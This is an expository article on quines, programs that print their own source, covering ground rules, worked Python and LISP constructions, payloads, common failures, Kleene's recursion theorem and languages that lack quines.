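# Quines: when a program can reproduce its own source, and when a modified program still can

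## What counts as a program that reproduces itself

A quine is a computer program that takes no input and prints exactly its own source code. The idea of a machine that copies itself is older than the word "quine". In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann began to work out how an automaton in a grid of cells could build a copy of itself and start the copy running. Bratley and Millo (1972), in *Self-Reproducing Programs*, asked in which programming languages someone could write a program that reproduces itself. They gave examples in SNOBOL, LISP, FORTRAN and ALGOL 60, and ran the first three on a computer at the University of Montreal. Unlike von Neumann's automaton, these programs only print the copy, and someone else has to run it.

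### Source, behaviour and the definition

A program begins as text. The following line is a complete program in Python, a widely used programming language:

`print("hi")`

These eleven characters are the program's source. They do nothing until someone gives them to an interpreter, a program that reads source and carries out its instructions. For some languages, programmers instead use a compiler, which translates the source into machine instructions beforehand, so the program can run even if the source has been deleted. The instruction `print` sends text to the screen, and the quotation marks show where that text begins and ends. The output is `hi`, without the quotation marks.

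Many programs also take input, which is anything that reaches them from outside while they run, such as words from a keyboard or the contents of a file. The program `print("hi " + input())` waits for a line of typing and prints it after the greeting, so typing `Ada` produces `hi Ada`. A program's behaviour is the map from every possible input to the resulting output. The map also includes any inputs on which the program runs forever. For a program that takes no input, like `print("hi")`, the map has a single entry.

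Two programs are functionally equivalent when they behave the same on every input, even if their sources differ. For example, `print("h" + "i")` joins two letters before printing them, and its source is five characters longer than that of `print("hi")`, but both programs print `hi`.

Now write run(p) for the output of a program p that receives no input. A quine is a non-empty program q for which

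run(q) = q

where the equals sign means the same characters in the same order. `print("hi")` is not a quine, since its output has two characters and its source eleven. Wrapping it in a second `print` gives a program that prints the first one, but the new program is longer again than its own output. It is not obvious from this that any program satisfies the equation. Here is one that does:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

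Anyone who runs this line sees the same 41 characters on the screen. The text between the single quotation marks is a description of the whole line with a gap in it, and the last instruction fills the gap. (Python's `print` also adds a line break at the end of what it prints, so strictly the source file has to end with a line break as well.)

The equation does not specify a language. A text's output depends on the interpreter that runs it, so a text is a quine in a particular language and may be gibberish in every other.

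### The ground rules

Bratley and Millo set three ground rules rather than attempt a formal definition. Most people who have posed the puzzle since then have used similar rules.

Under the first rule, the program must produce a copy of itself that is "in some sense exact". Source in 1972 often meant a deck of punched cards, and their SNOBOL program punched a second deck identical to the first, including every bracket, quotation mark and any continuation lines. The words "in some sense" cover their LISP program, which prints a list with the same structure as itself. LISP holds a program as nested lists, and two printouts of the same list can differ in their spacing. Rosetta Code, a website that collects solutions to the same task in many languages, still allows source to mean either the program's text or, in languages like LISP, the data structure. Where source means the exact string of characters,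 as in the equation above, a difference of one space disqualifies a copy.

The second rule forbids the program to read or write data files, with a possible exception for the file that receives the copy.

The third is that a self-reproducing program must be portable. It must not depend essentially on how a machine represents characters, numbers or other data internally, and it must make no special assumptions about the compiler. Many quines in the language C print an awkward double quotation mark by using the number that represents it, which is 34 in the common ASCII code. They work wherever the machine uses ASCII. In 1972 manufacturers used several incompatible codes, so a program that relied on such a number could reproduce itself on one computer and print rubbish on another. The word "essentially" allows some dependence on the machine, and Bratley and Millo made use of this. Their FORTRAN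 program relies on one word of their computer's memory holding ten characters, which they judged not to be crucial, and its first line is there only because their machine required it.

*Portable Self-Replicating C Contest* (Heuer, 1989) set much the same conditions for programmers on an internet discussion list. The program had to output its own source, and entrants could not safely assume that it could open a file containing that source. The code had to be strictly conforming ANSI C, the standardised form of the language, so it could not rely on tricks that work with only one compiler. Heuer also limited lines to 72 characters, explaining half-seriously that he wanted to distribute the winning entries on punched cards.

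### Trivial and excluded cases

The easiest way to print a program's source is to look it up. This Python program opens the file that contains it, reads the file and prints what it finds:

`print(open(__file__).read(), end="")`

The output matches the source to the last character, and the program is still not a quine. The contents of a file are an input, so the program breaks the second ground rule and the definition as well. The practical difference shows as soon as somebody touches the file. If the file changes after the interpreter has loaded the program but before the program reads it, the output is the new text and no longer that of the program that ran. If the file is gone, there is no output at all except an error message. The information needed for the copy is on the disk, and the program only fetches it. (That is a perfectly good way to make copies, and it is how most digital organisms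 and AI agents do it.)

Some languages make this distinction harder to draw because they let a running program access its own source. In old versions of BASIC, the one-line program `10 LIST` prints the program in memory, which is `10 LIST`. REXX has a function, `sourceline`, that returns any line of the running program. In the Rosetta Code (2007) discussion of the quine task, one contributor defended a REXX program of this sort, arguing that it opens no file. Another replied that `sourceline` falls into the same category as opening the source file. Esolang's *Quine*, an article in a wiki about deliberately odd programming languages, treats any access by a program to its own source as cheating, whether through the disk, memory or special features of the language.

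By that standard, one of Bratley and Millo's own four examples fails. Their LISP program defines a function, then uses the instruction `GET` to retrieve the function's stored definition and print it. It reads no data file, so it satisfies their second rule as written. The stricter convention is better for studying what a program can do from its own text alone, because a program that can retrieve its source with a built-in instruction doesn't have to construct it.

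In many scripting languages, an empty file is a valid program. It prints nothing, so its output is identical to its source. It also satisfies all three ground rules, since it reads no files and relies on no character codes. Rusinkiewicz (1994) entered an empty file in the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, a competition for ingeniously unreadable programs, as the world's smallest self-replicating program, "Guaranteed." The judges said that people had submitted supposed record-holders nearly every year, all of them too big. They conceded that the file was not strictly a valid C program, gave it the prize for the worst abuse of the rules, and announced a minimum size of one character for future entries.

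Puzzle-setters now explicitly exclude the empty program. *Obligatory Quine Challenge*, a contest on the question-and-answer site Codidact, requires a "non-empty" program, and Code Golf Stack Exchange's *quine tag wiki* has the same exclusion for its own contests, where the shortest program wins. They exclude it because it has no source to reproduce, and its output matches its source only because both are blank.

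The next smallest candidate is a lone literal, a piece of source that stands for a fixed value, such as the number `42`. Many languages have an interactive mode in which the interpreter reads a line, evaluates it and displays the value without an instruction to print. Entering `42` in Python's interactive mode displays `42`, but a file containing only `42` prints nothing when run as a program. Whether the text reproduces itself therefore depends on how the interpreter runs it. A contributor to the discussion at Rosetta Code objected that a quine has to be a computation that produces its own image, whereas a number that evaluates to itself computes nothing. The Codidact contest makes this a rule by refusing programs that consist of a single section of data.

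The rule is sensible but leaves some cases unclear. Another contributor described an expression in Scheme, a relative of LISP, that applies a function to an argument and evaluates to a copy of itself. This is a real computation with the same two-part structure as an ordinary quine. But the expression has no print instruction, so it displays nothing when compiled and run outside the interactive mode. Whether it counts depends on whether a program must display the value itself or can leave that to the interpreter. The other contributor who answered only suggested a note in the documentation.

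Bratley and Millo gave the most extreme case, a language they invented and called L. Any text, even a shopping list, is a valid program in L as long as a special mark shows where it ends, and running the program copies each character to the output. The L program `print("hi")` therefore outputs `print("hi")`. Every program in L reproduces itself and can do nothing else. They added that most computers already have an interpreter for L, the utility that copies files, and wondered whether an L compiler might be worth having for texts that people reproduce often.

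L breaks none of the ground rules, and every non-empty program in it satisfies the equation run(q) = q. But the interpreter does all the copying, so self-reproduction is not an achievement of any particular program. Esolang repeats Douglas Hofstadter's point that a sheet of paper is not a quine merely because a photocopier can copy it. Bratley and Millo concluded that their question was interesting only for widely known and well standardised languages, which nobody designed with self-reproduction in mind. That restriction excludes L but not `42`, because some of those languages echo values, so only convention decides whether a lone literal counts. In languages of ordinary computational power, these shortcuts are unnecessary because Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that proper quines exist.

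### The name

Bratley and Millo had no short word for these programs. Hofstadter coined "quine" in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and, according to Arbital, an online reference on mathematics, applied it to English phrases. He named it after the logician Willard Van Orman Quine, who had looked for a sentence that calls itself false without using the words "this sentence". Quine (1976), in *The Ways of Paradox*, an essay first published in 1962, does this with the nine words "yields a falsehood when appended to its own quotation". Writing the phrase twice, with quotation marks around only the first occurrence, produces a sentence that says appending the phrase to its own quotation yields a falsehood. The result of doing so is that same sentence, so it is true if and only if it is false. A self-reproducing program also uses one text twice, once in quotation marks and once without, but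 it creates no paradox because printing a text makes no claim about whether anything is true.

### Three different questions

Suppose somebody alters the source of a quine q to get a different program p. People who ask whether p "still reproduces" may mean either of two things, both distinct from the question of whether quines exist.

- Can a program print its own source? This asks for a q with run(q) = q, and the 41-character line above is an answer for Python.
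- Can a changed program print the original's source? This asks for a p that differs from q, with run(p) = q.
- Can a changed program print its own changed source? This asks for a p that differs from q, with run(p) = p, which makes p a quine in its own right.

In 2012, a Rosetta Code contributor complained that a REXX program on the site had 52 lines but printed 53. Another contributor had a 53-line copy on his own machine that printed itself exactly. The site's version lacked a line break at the end. Both programs printed the same 53 lines, so the shorter one, a changed copy, printed the original's source instead of its own, and only the longer one was a quine. When the second contributor saved the shorter program's output and ran it, he had a working quine again.

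No altered program can give both results, because a program without input has only one output, and that output cannot equal two different texts.

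## How a quine is built

A program cannot print its own source just by quoting it. Wrapping `print("hi")` in another `print` adds at least nine characters, for the word, the brackets and the quotation marks, and none of them appear in the output. Each further layer does the same, so the output is always shorter than the program. *Self Aware Programs*, an online tutorial, gives the general rule that a program which only prints a fixed text is longer than that text. Lynn writes in *Quines* that nested print instructions are always off by one, because the outermost instruction is missing from the output.

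### One text, used twice

The rule applies only to programs that print a stored text once. For example, the 14-character program `print("ha"*50)` prints 100 characters because it repeats its two stored letters 50 times. A quine needs to use its stored text only twice.

*Self Aware Programs* builds such a quine from instructions in plain English. The program opens with a line announcing a text called A, gives A in quotation marks, and ends with three instructions. A's four lines are copies of the announcement and the three instructions. When the program runs, it prints A's first line, then all of A in quotation marks, then A without its first line. These parts are one, four and three lines long, and together they reproduce the program's eight lines.

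A quine has a data part, which is stored text, and a code part, which expands that text into the full source. The data part describes only the code part. It doesn't need to describe itself, because the program can reproduce the data part by printing the stored text in quotation marks.

Lynn borrows an analogy from *Scientific American* for this step. An architect wants a blueprint for duplicating a studio that contains the blueprint itself. If the blueprint included a drawing of itself, that drawing would have to include another, and so on without end. The architect instead includes a photocopier in the plans. The builders construct the new studio, photocopy the blueprint and leave the copy inside. Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton has the same two separate tasks, building from a description and copying the description.

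### The 31-character quine, step by step

LMU's *Quine Programs*, a university web page with quines in thirteen languages, gives this one for Python:

`s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`

It is the 41-character line from the previous section with the ten spaces removed and the name `s` in place of `c`. The first half stores a text of 16 characters under the name `s`:

`s=%r;print(s%%s)`

The quotation marks around it in the source are not part of what `s` holds.

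The second half prints the result of `s%s`. Between two numbers, the percent sign gives the remainder of a division. When a text stands on the left, Python treats that text as a template and fills its gaps with whatever stands on the right. Here `s` is on both sides, so Python inserts the text into itself. It works through the template from left to right:

| Piece of the template | What Python does | Output | Characters |
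|---|---|---|---|
| `s=` | copies it | `s=` | 2 |
| `%r` | inserts `s` in quotation marks | `'s=%r;print(s%%s)'` | 18 |
| `;print(s` | copies it | `;print(s` | 8 |
| `%%` | writes a single percent sign | `%` | 1 |
| `s)` | copies it | `s)` | 2 |

The outputs, joined together, are the 31 characters of the program.

The mark `%r` inserts a value after converting it with a function called `repr`, according to *2.3.6.2 String Formatting Operations*, an old page of Python's official documentation. For a text, `repr` returns the form a programmer would type in source code, including the quotation marks. Python does not search the inserted text for more gaps to fill, so the `%r` and `%%` inside it stay unchanged.

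The template contains a double percent sign because it has to produce the single one in the code part, `s%s`. Python turns `%%` into one ordinary percent sign and needs no value for it. If the template had `%s` there instead, Python would treat it as another gap and stop with an error because there is no second value to fill it.

As with the 41-character line, the file has to end with a line break to match the one that `print` adds, so it has 32 characters on disk. Anyone who wants a file without one can tell `print` to add nothing at the end:

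`s='s=%r;print(s%%s,end="")';print(s%s,end="")`

LMU's version for this case uses `sep` where this line uses `end`, so it does not work. `sep` controls what Python prints between items, so the line break still appears in the output but not in the file.

The data part of the 31-character program is the quoted text, and the code part is the remaining 13 characters, `s=` and `;print(s%s)`. The stored text consists of those 13 characters, `%r`, and one extra percent sign.

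### Three ways to use the stored text

Inserting a text into itself is substitution, the most common way to write a quine in Python. A second method is to apply a function to its own text. The classic example is a LISP program that Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, quotes with the name `x` in place of `f`:

`((lambda (f) (list f (list 'quote f))) '(lambda (f) (list f (list 'quote f))))`

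`lambda (f)` makes a function that takes one argument and names it `f`, and `list` builds a list from whatever follows it. The apostrophe makes LISP treat the next expression as data instead of evaluating it. LISP applies a function to the argument written after it, so this program applies a function to a quoted copy of that function.

The function D takes any expression x and returns the two-item list `(x 'x)`, which is a LISP program that applies x to the text of x. The quine is `(D 'D)`. Evaluating it gives D its own text, so D returns `(D 'D)`, the quine again. Moss calls a program with this property "diag", for diagonalisation, the logician's term for applying something to itself.

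As with the Scheme expression from the Rosetta Code discussion, the copy appears on the screen only in an interactive mode that displays values. Some LISP systems also print the word `quote` where the source has an apostrophe, so the output is the same nested list but a different string of characters.

Moss writes that he has seen no Python quine of this kind on the internet. Karper (2013), in *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability*, a bachelor's thesis from Bern, had already given a recipe for one. Karper defines a function that prints its argument twice, first bare and then in brackets and quotation marks, and hands that function its own source. His program is in an older version of Python, but the idea fits on one line of the current language:

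`(lambda x:print(x+'('+repr(x)+')'))("(lambda x:print(x+'('+repr(x)+')'))")`

This program has 74 characters: 35 for the function, 35 for its quoted copy, and four for a pair of quotation marks and a pair of brackets. Unlike the LISP version, it prints its own copy, which matches the source character for character, again with a line break at the end of the file.

A third method stores the working instructions as text and then runs the text:

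`s='print("s=%r;exec(s)"%s)';exec(s)`

The instruction `exec` runs a text as Python. Here `s` holds a complete print instruction of 23 characters. When `exec` runs it, Python fills the template `s=%r;exec(s)` with the value of `s` and prints the 35 characters of the program. The only percent sign in the template is the one in `%r`, so nothing needs doubling. Esolang quotes Hofstadter's remark that in a self-reproducing program "one string functions in two ways: first as program, and second as data". That is literally true here, since Python runs the string and then prints it.

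LMU considers a JavaScript quine of this sort "really close to cheating" because it relies on `eval`, JavaScript's counterpart of `exec`. The objection is weak because `exec` runs only the text that the program gives it, and that text is already in the program's source. It doesn't open a file or look up the running program's source. Lynn excludes BASIC's `LIST` because the same instruction has different effects in different programs. That reason doesn't apply to `exec`, which does the same thing in any program if given the same text and stored values.

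Another of LMU's JavaScript examples is closer to cheating. It defines a function and joins it to a piece of text, which makes JavaScript convert the function into its source code. LMU calls this "right on the borderline", but it breaks LMU's own rule against introspection, meaning a program's ability to inspect itself.

### Carrying a payload

A quine can reproduce more than the code it needs to copy itself. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) pointed out that a self-reproducing program can carry an "arbitrary amount of excess baggage" along with its main algorithm. His example, a C program, carries a comment, a note for human readers that the compiler ignores. Baggage is a payload if it does something besides reproduce the program when the program runs.

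Take the seven-character payload `n=2**10`, which computes 1,024 and stores the result. A substitution quine can carry it like this:

`s='s=%r;n=2**10;print(s%%s)';n=2**10;print(s%s)`

And this is the executed form with the same payload:

`s='n=2**10;print("s=%r;exec(s)"%s)';exec(s)`

Both lines are quines. In the substitution form, the payload appears in the code part, where Python runs it, and again in the data part, so that the copy will contain it. In the executed form, it appears only in the data part, and Python runs and copies it from there.

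Each appearance of the payload adds its length plus one character for a semicolon. For a payload of k characters, the substitution quine has 31 + 2(k + 1) characters and the executed one has 35 + (k + 1). With k = 1,000, for example a line that sets `n` to a 998-digit number, the totals are 2,033 and 1,036. Both forms have 39 characters when the payload has three, such as `n=1`, and the executed form is shorter for any longer payload.

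According to Rosetta Code, the usual quine consists of two identical parts, one as plain code and one quoted. That description fits the self-application line exactly and the 31-character quine approximately. A self-reproducing program need not hold everything twice, though people often stretch the description into a claim that it must. In the executed form, only the ten characters in `s=` and `;exec(s)` are doubled, appearing once as code and once inside the template, and a longer payload doesn't change that number.

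A substitution quine can avoid the doubling too, if it keeps the payload in a string of its own:

`t='n=2**10';s='t=%r;s=%r;exec(t);print(s%%(t,s))';exec(t);print(s%(t,s))`

The template now has two gaps, one for each string, and the payload appears once. With a payload of 1,000 characters, the program is 1,065 characters long. If the payload is only text, such as a poem or a licence notice, the program can leave out both appearances of `exec(t);` and still reproduce the text.

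Any code that the interpreter runs directly from the source has to appear twice, because the program also needs a description of that code to print it. C has no instruction like `exec`, so a C quine normally contains its working payload twice. A programmer could avoid this duplication by including a small interpreter in the quine and writing the payload in that interpreter's language. The interpreter would then appear twice, so this makes the quine shorter only if the payload is long enough.

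The two appearances of a payload can also differ in length, since the data part can use any code the program can decode. Thompson's program stores its text as a list with one character per line, so a 1,000-character comment adds 1,000 lines to the list. One of Lynn's quines, written in Haskell, begins its data with 109, 97, 105, 110, which stands for `main`, so the second appearance of a payload is several times as long as the first. Compressed data could be much shorter than the code it describes, but the code part would have to include instructions for decompressing it.

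Moss describes quines in all languages as "pretty much the same, except for inessential details", and offers his classification to explain why. His proofs concern small formal languages in which programs can be joined together, applied to each other and applied to themselves. His paper does not fully cover quines that use substitution. The quines here do all share the same plan, in which the program stores a text and uses it in two ways. But the choice of form matters for a program with a large payload, because it nearly halves the length of the source.

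### How quines usually fail

Most failed quines are wrong by a character or two, and many run without an error message. The reliable test is to save the output to a file and have the computer compare it with the source.

Quotation marks cause the most trouble. Suppose the payload is `m="it's"`. The data part of the 31-character quine begins and ends with an apostrophe, so Python takes the one in `it's` as the end of the stored text and refuses to run the program. The remedy is an escape, a backslash that marks the next character as ordinary text:

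`s='s=%r;m="it\'s";print(s%%s)';m="it's";print(s%s)`

This works because `repr` writes the same backslash when it quotes the text. It chooses quotation marks and escapes by fixed rules, so the programmer has to type the data part exactly as `repr` would write it.

In languages without an equivalent of `%r`, a quine needs another way to print quotation marks, because it cannot simply include them in its quoted text. C quines usually insert them by character number. One of LMU's Perl examples avoids the problem by enclosing the text in `q(` and `)`, which Perl accepts in place of quotation marks.

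Backslashes fail less visibly. In the payload `m="a\n"`, the two characters `\n` stand for a line break. Copied unchanged into the data part, they become a real line break in the stored text, and the program prints this:

```
s='s=%r;m="a\n";print(s%%s)';m="a
";print(s%s)
```

The original runs without error, but its output is not a valid program because the second quotation on the first line never closes. Writing `\\n` in the data part and `\n` in the code part fixes this. In the substitution form, percent signs in the payload must also be doubled. The payload `n=7%4` has to appear as `n=7%%4` in the template, or Python will treat `%4` as the start of a gap and stop with an error. In the executed form, the payload lies outside the template, so its percent signs stay single. A payload with escapes or doubled percent signs takes up slightly more space than the formulas above give.

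A missing or extra line break at the end of the file is invisible on the screen and can be found only by comparing the source with the output. Whether the file should end with a line break depends on the language. Python's `print` and JavaScript's `console.log` add one to the output, while C's `printf` does not. Some text editors add a line break to the end of every file they save, which suits the Python quine but breaks the C one. Karper's file also has to begin with a blank line, because his stored text begins with a line break.

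A payload can also interfere with the copying by reassigning `s`, which holds the program's data part. With the payload `s=1`, the substitution quine prints `0`, because `s%s` is now the remainder when 1 is divided by 1.

Payloads that print something cause a different problem. With `print("hi")` as its payload, the program prints `hi` on one line and its own source on the next. The output is now longer than the source, and someone who saves it and runs it gets an error, because `hi` means nothing in Python. The payload could write to a file or to the separate channel for error messages instead. It can also keep printing to the screen if whatever it prints is part of the source as well. Python ignores everything on a line after the sign `#`, so this two-line program is a quine:

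```
#hi
s='s=%r;print("#hi");print(s%%s)';print("#hi");print(s%s)
```

The payload prints the first line and the rest of the program prints the second.

Some programs that look like quines do not print their own source exactly, but their output is a quine. Moss's Python example passes three items to `print`, which puts a space between each item and the next, so the output has two spaces that the source lacks. Those spaces fall outside the stored text and do not affect what the program does, so the output prints itself exactly when run. Thompson says the same of his own example, which is "not precisely a self-reproducing program" but produces one. The listing in his lecture writes the stored text as characters in quotation marks, but the program prints it as decimal numbers. The output already has the text in decimal numbers, so it reproduces itself exactly.

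## Which programming languages allow self-reproduction

Python, LISP and C all have quines, though none of them was designed with self-reproduction in mind. The reason is a general theorem about computation that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, known as Kleene's second recursion theorem or simply the recursion theorem. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, points out that Kleene's proof in essence builds a self-reproducing program, although no computer existed at the time to run one.

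### The theorem and its two conditions

A function is computable if some program computes it. Write run(p, y) for the output of a program p on input y, and run(p, x, y) for its output on two inputs. The theorem states that for every computable function f(x, y) there is a program e such that, for every input y,

run(e, y) = f(e, y)

If the computation of f(e, y) never ends, e also runs forever on input y. The same text, e, is run as a program on the left side of the equation and given to f as input on the right.

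Suppose f(x, y) is the character at position y in the text x. By the theorem, some program takes a number and prints the character at that position in its own source. Here is one in Python:

`s='s=%r;print((s%%s)[int(input())])';print((s%s)[int(input())])`

The expression `s%s` rebuilds the whole source, as in the 31-character quine, and the square brackets pick out one character. Python counts positions from zero, so typing `0` produces `s` and typing `1` produces `=`. In *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, Fenner (2024) tells students that they can write a program as if it had its own description "for free". He adds that this is a simplification, because the program first has to compute that description when it runs.

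The theorem applies to every acceptable programming system, which is a language that meets two conditions. The first is that it has an interpreter for itself, meaning a program u in the language with

run(u, p, y) = run(p, y)

for every program p and input y. In Python such a program is short because the instruction `exec` does most of the work.

The second condition is that a computation can fix one input of a program in advance. Take this program, which reads two pieces of text and joins them:

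`a=input();b=input();print(a+b)`

To fix the first input as `Ada`, a programmer replaces the first instruction:

`a='Ada';b=input();print(a+b)`

The new program needs only one input and does what the old one would have done with `Ada` as its first. The condition requires a single computable function, here called fix, that makes this kind of edit for every program p and every text x:

run(fix(p, x), y) = run(p, x, y)

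Textbooks call this the s-m-n theorem, where s is the function, m is the number of inputs it fixes, and n is the number it leaves open.

Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives the same two conditions for a numbered list of all the functions that programs can compute. Jones lists the ability to compute every computable function as a separate condition. Nearly all general-purpose languages have this ability, which is called Turing-completeness.

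### Kleene's proof

Start with any computable f. Since fix is computable as well, so is the function that takes x and y and returns f(fix(x, x), y). Some program p′ therefore computes it:

run(p′, x, y) = f(fix(x, x), y)

Now let e be fix(p′, p′), the program p′ with its own source as its first input. The rest is substitution:

1. run(e, y) = run(fix(p′, p′), y), by the choice of e.
2. run(fix(p′, p′), y) = run(p′, p′, y), by the s-m-n theorem.
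3. run(p′, p′, y) = f(fix(p′, p′), y), because that is what p′ computes when x is p′.
4. f(fix(p′, p′), y) = f(e, y), again by the choice of e.

Choosing f(x, y) = x gives a program that prints its own source whatever its input. A quine takes no input, but the proof still works if we remove y from every line and use fix to supply a program's only input.

The 31-character quine `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)` follows this proof exactly if we treat a template with a gap as a program that has not yet received its input.

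| In the proof | In the quine |
|---|---|
| a program with one input | a template with the gap `%r` |
| fix(p, x) | `p%x`, which fills the gap in `p` with `x` in quotation marks |
| p′ | the stored text, `s=%r;print(s%%s)` |
| fix(x, x), as p′ computes it | `s%s` |
| f, which returns its input unchanged | `print` with nothing done to the text first |
| e = fix(p′, p′) | all 31 characters |

A different f changes only what happens to the text after `s%s` has rebuilt it. If f returns the length of x, the result is

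`s='s=%r;print(len(s%%s))';print(len(s%s))`

which has 41 characters and prints `41`.

When Jones writes e out in full, it contains the code for f and fix, followed by a quoted copy of p′ that contains both again.

### The diagonal proof, and how fast the programs run

A second proof runs a program on its own source instead of inserting the source into the program. Fenner gives it for Turing machines, simple model computers in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table. Moss gives it in general terms. Let q be a program that takes a text x and outputs the source of another program, one that on input y computes f(run(x, x), y). Then let e be run(q, q), the program that q outputs when its input is q itself. By the definition of q,

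run(e, y) = f(run(q, q), y) = f(e, y)

The LISP quine `(D 'D)` from the previous section belongs to this family because D returns it when applied to its own text.

Both proofs show how to write the programs they describe, so Jones compared the results on a computer. He used 1#, a language by Moss in which programs and data are both strings of the symbols `1` and `#`. Kleene's construction took about twice as long to run as the diagonal one. Even for a small f, the diagonal version's program e took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps to build its own source before it looked at its input. It spent much of that time scanning strings one symbol at a time. Jones found that Kleene's construction needs only a fixed number of steps in a language that can refer to a stored text without copying it, and he sketched how to do the same for the diagonal one. There is therefore no reason to expect the factor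 of two in other languages.

Some choices of f make the program take far longer to run. Let f(x, n) be 1 when n is 0, and otherwise n times run(x, n − 1). The resulting program e computes the factorial of n, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, by running its own source on the next smaller number. This is recursion, and the theorem gets its name from supplying recursion even to languages with no instruction for it. Because f has to run x, it needs the interpreter. In 1989 Jones and three colleagues tried this and expected the time to grow in proportion to n. It grew exponentially, because the interpreter was interpreting itself, n levels deep. Jones remarks that the diagonal construction would have the same problem.

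They fixed this by giving the language a constant whose value is the source of the running program. The factorial then took time proportional to n. The constant was easy to provide because an interpreter always has access to the program it is running, but using it in a quine is cheating under the usual rules.

### A language weaker than the theorem requires

Neither proof uses the interpreter. It is needed only when f itself has to run a program, as in the factorial example, and not when f just prints a text. Jones notes that the constructions also contain no recursion or nested loops.

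He demonstrates how little they need with TINY, a language by Guillaume Bonfante and Benjamin Greenbaum. Data in TINY are nested lists, as in LISP. A program can store a value under a name, write a constant, split a list into its first item and the rest, and put an item at the front of a list. It runs its instructions once, in order, without loops or tests. A TINY program can examine only the parts of its input within a fixed distance of the top of the list, so the language is far from Turing-complete and cannot contain its own interpreter. It can still perform fix, because fixing an input only requires taking a program's list apart and reassembling it with one more instruction at the front. Kleene's construction therefore works in TINY, and choosing f(x, y) = x gives a TINY program that outputs its own source.

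The two conditions guarantee quines, but a language can have quines without meeting both. Fenner's statement that the theorem applies to any general-purpose programming language is correct but somewhat understated.

### Languages without quines

The simplest language without quines has a single instruction, which prints the text between its quotation marks. A program's output is always shorter than its source, as with the nested print instructions in the previous section. Programs in this language take no input, so none can be set to a fixed value.

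A language can also lack quines even if it is computationally powerful. One example is a version of Python whose interpreter adds a space to the output whenever a program finishes without reading input and its output matches its source. This language has no quines, but programs that read input work as before, so it can compute everything that Python can. It can also print any text t, because many programs print t and at most one of them is identical to t.

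What it lacks is a procedure that can fix a program's only input and always finishes. Suppose there were such a function fix. A program p′ that reads a text x and prints fix(x, x) would run normally, because it reads input. Then fix(p′, p′) would be a program without input that prints fix(p′, p′), which is a quine, and the language has none. If a program halts on the input in question, a procedure can run it and then write an instruction that prints the result. But if the program runs forever, so does the procedure. Fixing one input out of two still works, and accordingly this program prints its own source after reading a line of typing and ignoring it:

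`s='s=%r;input();print(s%%s)';input();print(s%s)`

It is not a quine only because it reads input.

A language can also lack quines because every program must contain a character that no program can print. Suppose every program in another version of Python has to begin with a dollar sign, and the print instruction drops all dollar signs from its output. Programs can still compute any number and print any result in the remaining characters, but none can print its own source, because the dollar sign at the start would be missing.

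This is consistent with the recursion theorem, which applies to the dollar language because the language has an interpreter and inputs are easy to fix. The classical theorem is about numbers. Logicians list all the programs in order and use each program's place in the list as its name. The theorem then provides a program that outputs its own number, and the dollar language has such a program. Higuchi warns that outputting a program's number and printing its source text involve different encodings. To get from the first to the second, a program must be able to print every character that its syntax requires. Jones builds this into his definition by requiring every program to be a possible piece of data, and every computable function on the data to have a program. The dollar language doesn't meet the second requirement because it can't compute the function that returns its input unchanged.

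Bratley and Millo ran into this problem in ALGOL 60, a language in practical use. ALGOL 60 has different marks for opening and closing a string, and its definition leaves printing to external procedures. With one set of procedures, they could not print the closing mark. A different set can remove the difficulty without changing what the language can compute. Whether a language has a quine may therefore depend on its print instructions, a detail that theorists usually ignore.

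### Moss's classification

The recursion theorem establishes that quines exist but doesn't determine how many essentially different ones there are. Moss studies this question in systems small enough that he can list every quine.

His programs work on a single register, a place that holds text. There are two ways to combine programs. The expression x + y means "do x, then y", and x @ y means whatever is left in the register after running x with the text of y in it. The first system has two basic programs. One is e, the empty program (unrelated to the e of the recursion theorem). The other is d, which replaces a text x in the register with a program that writes x at the end of the register and then runs x. The main equation describes the effect of running d @ x on a text y:

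(d @ x) @ y = x @ (y + x)

Running d @ d on an empty register therefore gives d @ (e + d). Since e + d is d, the result is d @ d, so the program is a quine and a small example of the diagonal construction.

Moss proves that d @ d is the only non-empty quine in the system. He first shows that any non-empty quine, in its simplest form, must look like d @ u. Running it gives u @ u, which the equations may simplify further. If u contains n copies of d, then u @ u contains 2n, and simplification never lowers that number as long as e does not occur in the expression. But the result has to be d @ u, which contains n + 1 copies. So 2n is at most n + 1, which means n is at most 1. Since u is not empty, it has to be d.

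The second system adds a program w, which replaces a text x in the register with the instruction to write x. This means d is no longer basic, because d @ x equals (w @ x) + x, the instruction to write x followed by x itself. Moss again finds exactly one non-empty quine, (w @ d) + d, the same program as before. Adding w also creates pairs of programs that print each other. If he keeps w and removes d, no non-empty quine remains. A quine seems to need the text both with and without quotation marks, and w alone can only produce the quoted text.

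Moss prints the proof for the first system but omits the proof for the second, a long case analysis, for lack of space. The result about w alone is a corollary of the second classification.

Moss claims that someone who can do nothing but join programs together and use a fixed diagonal program, d, has only one way to write a quine. This uniqueness applies to expressions in a small algebra. Moss says explicitly that he does not claim it for Python, which has infinitely many quines, if only because a programmer can add comments. Real languages also offer many ways to write d, and each gives a quine with a different source.

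Moss's classification leaves out quines made by substitution, and his systems do not cover Kleene's proof either, because he considers it more about substitution than diagonalisation. Every expression in his systems stands for a program, but the text stored in the 31-character quine, `s=%r;print(s%%s)`, is not a valid Python program until something fills the gap. His results therefore show that diagonal quines are alike, but they do not cover most Python quines, which are not diagonal. Moss also wonders whether languages that do not let programs apply to other programs can have a version of d, though such languages would still have quines.

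### Does the interpreter do the real work?

A sceptic might credit a Python quine's self-reproduction to the interpreter rather than the program, since the interpreter supplies the quotation marks, fills the gap and prints the characters. This objection is right for Bratley and Millo's invented language L, where running any text copies it to the output.

We can check whether the program or the interpreter is responsible for reproduction by changing the program and keeping the interpreter. In L, every text still reproduces, but in Python almost none do, and deleting a single percent sign from the 31-character quine is enough to stop it. The Python interpreter is the same before and after the deletion, so the difference must lie in the source. TINY is a stronger example, because its few list operations don't refer to the running program. By contrast, in the language that Jones and his colleagues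 extended in 1989, a program obtains its source by naming a constant, and the interpreter supplies the text.

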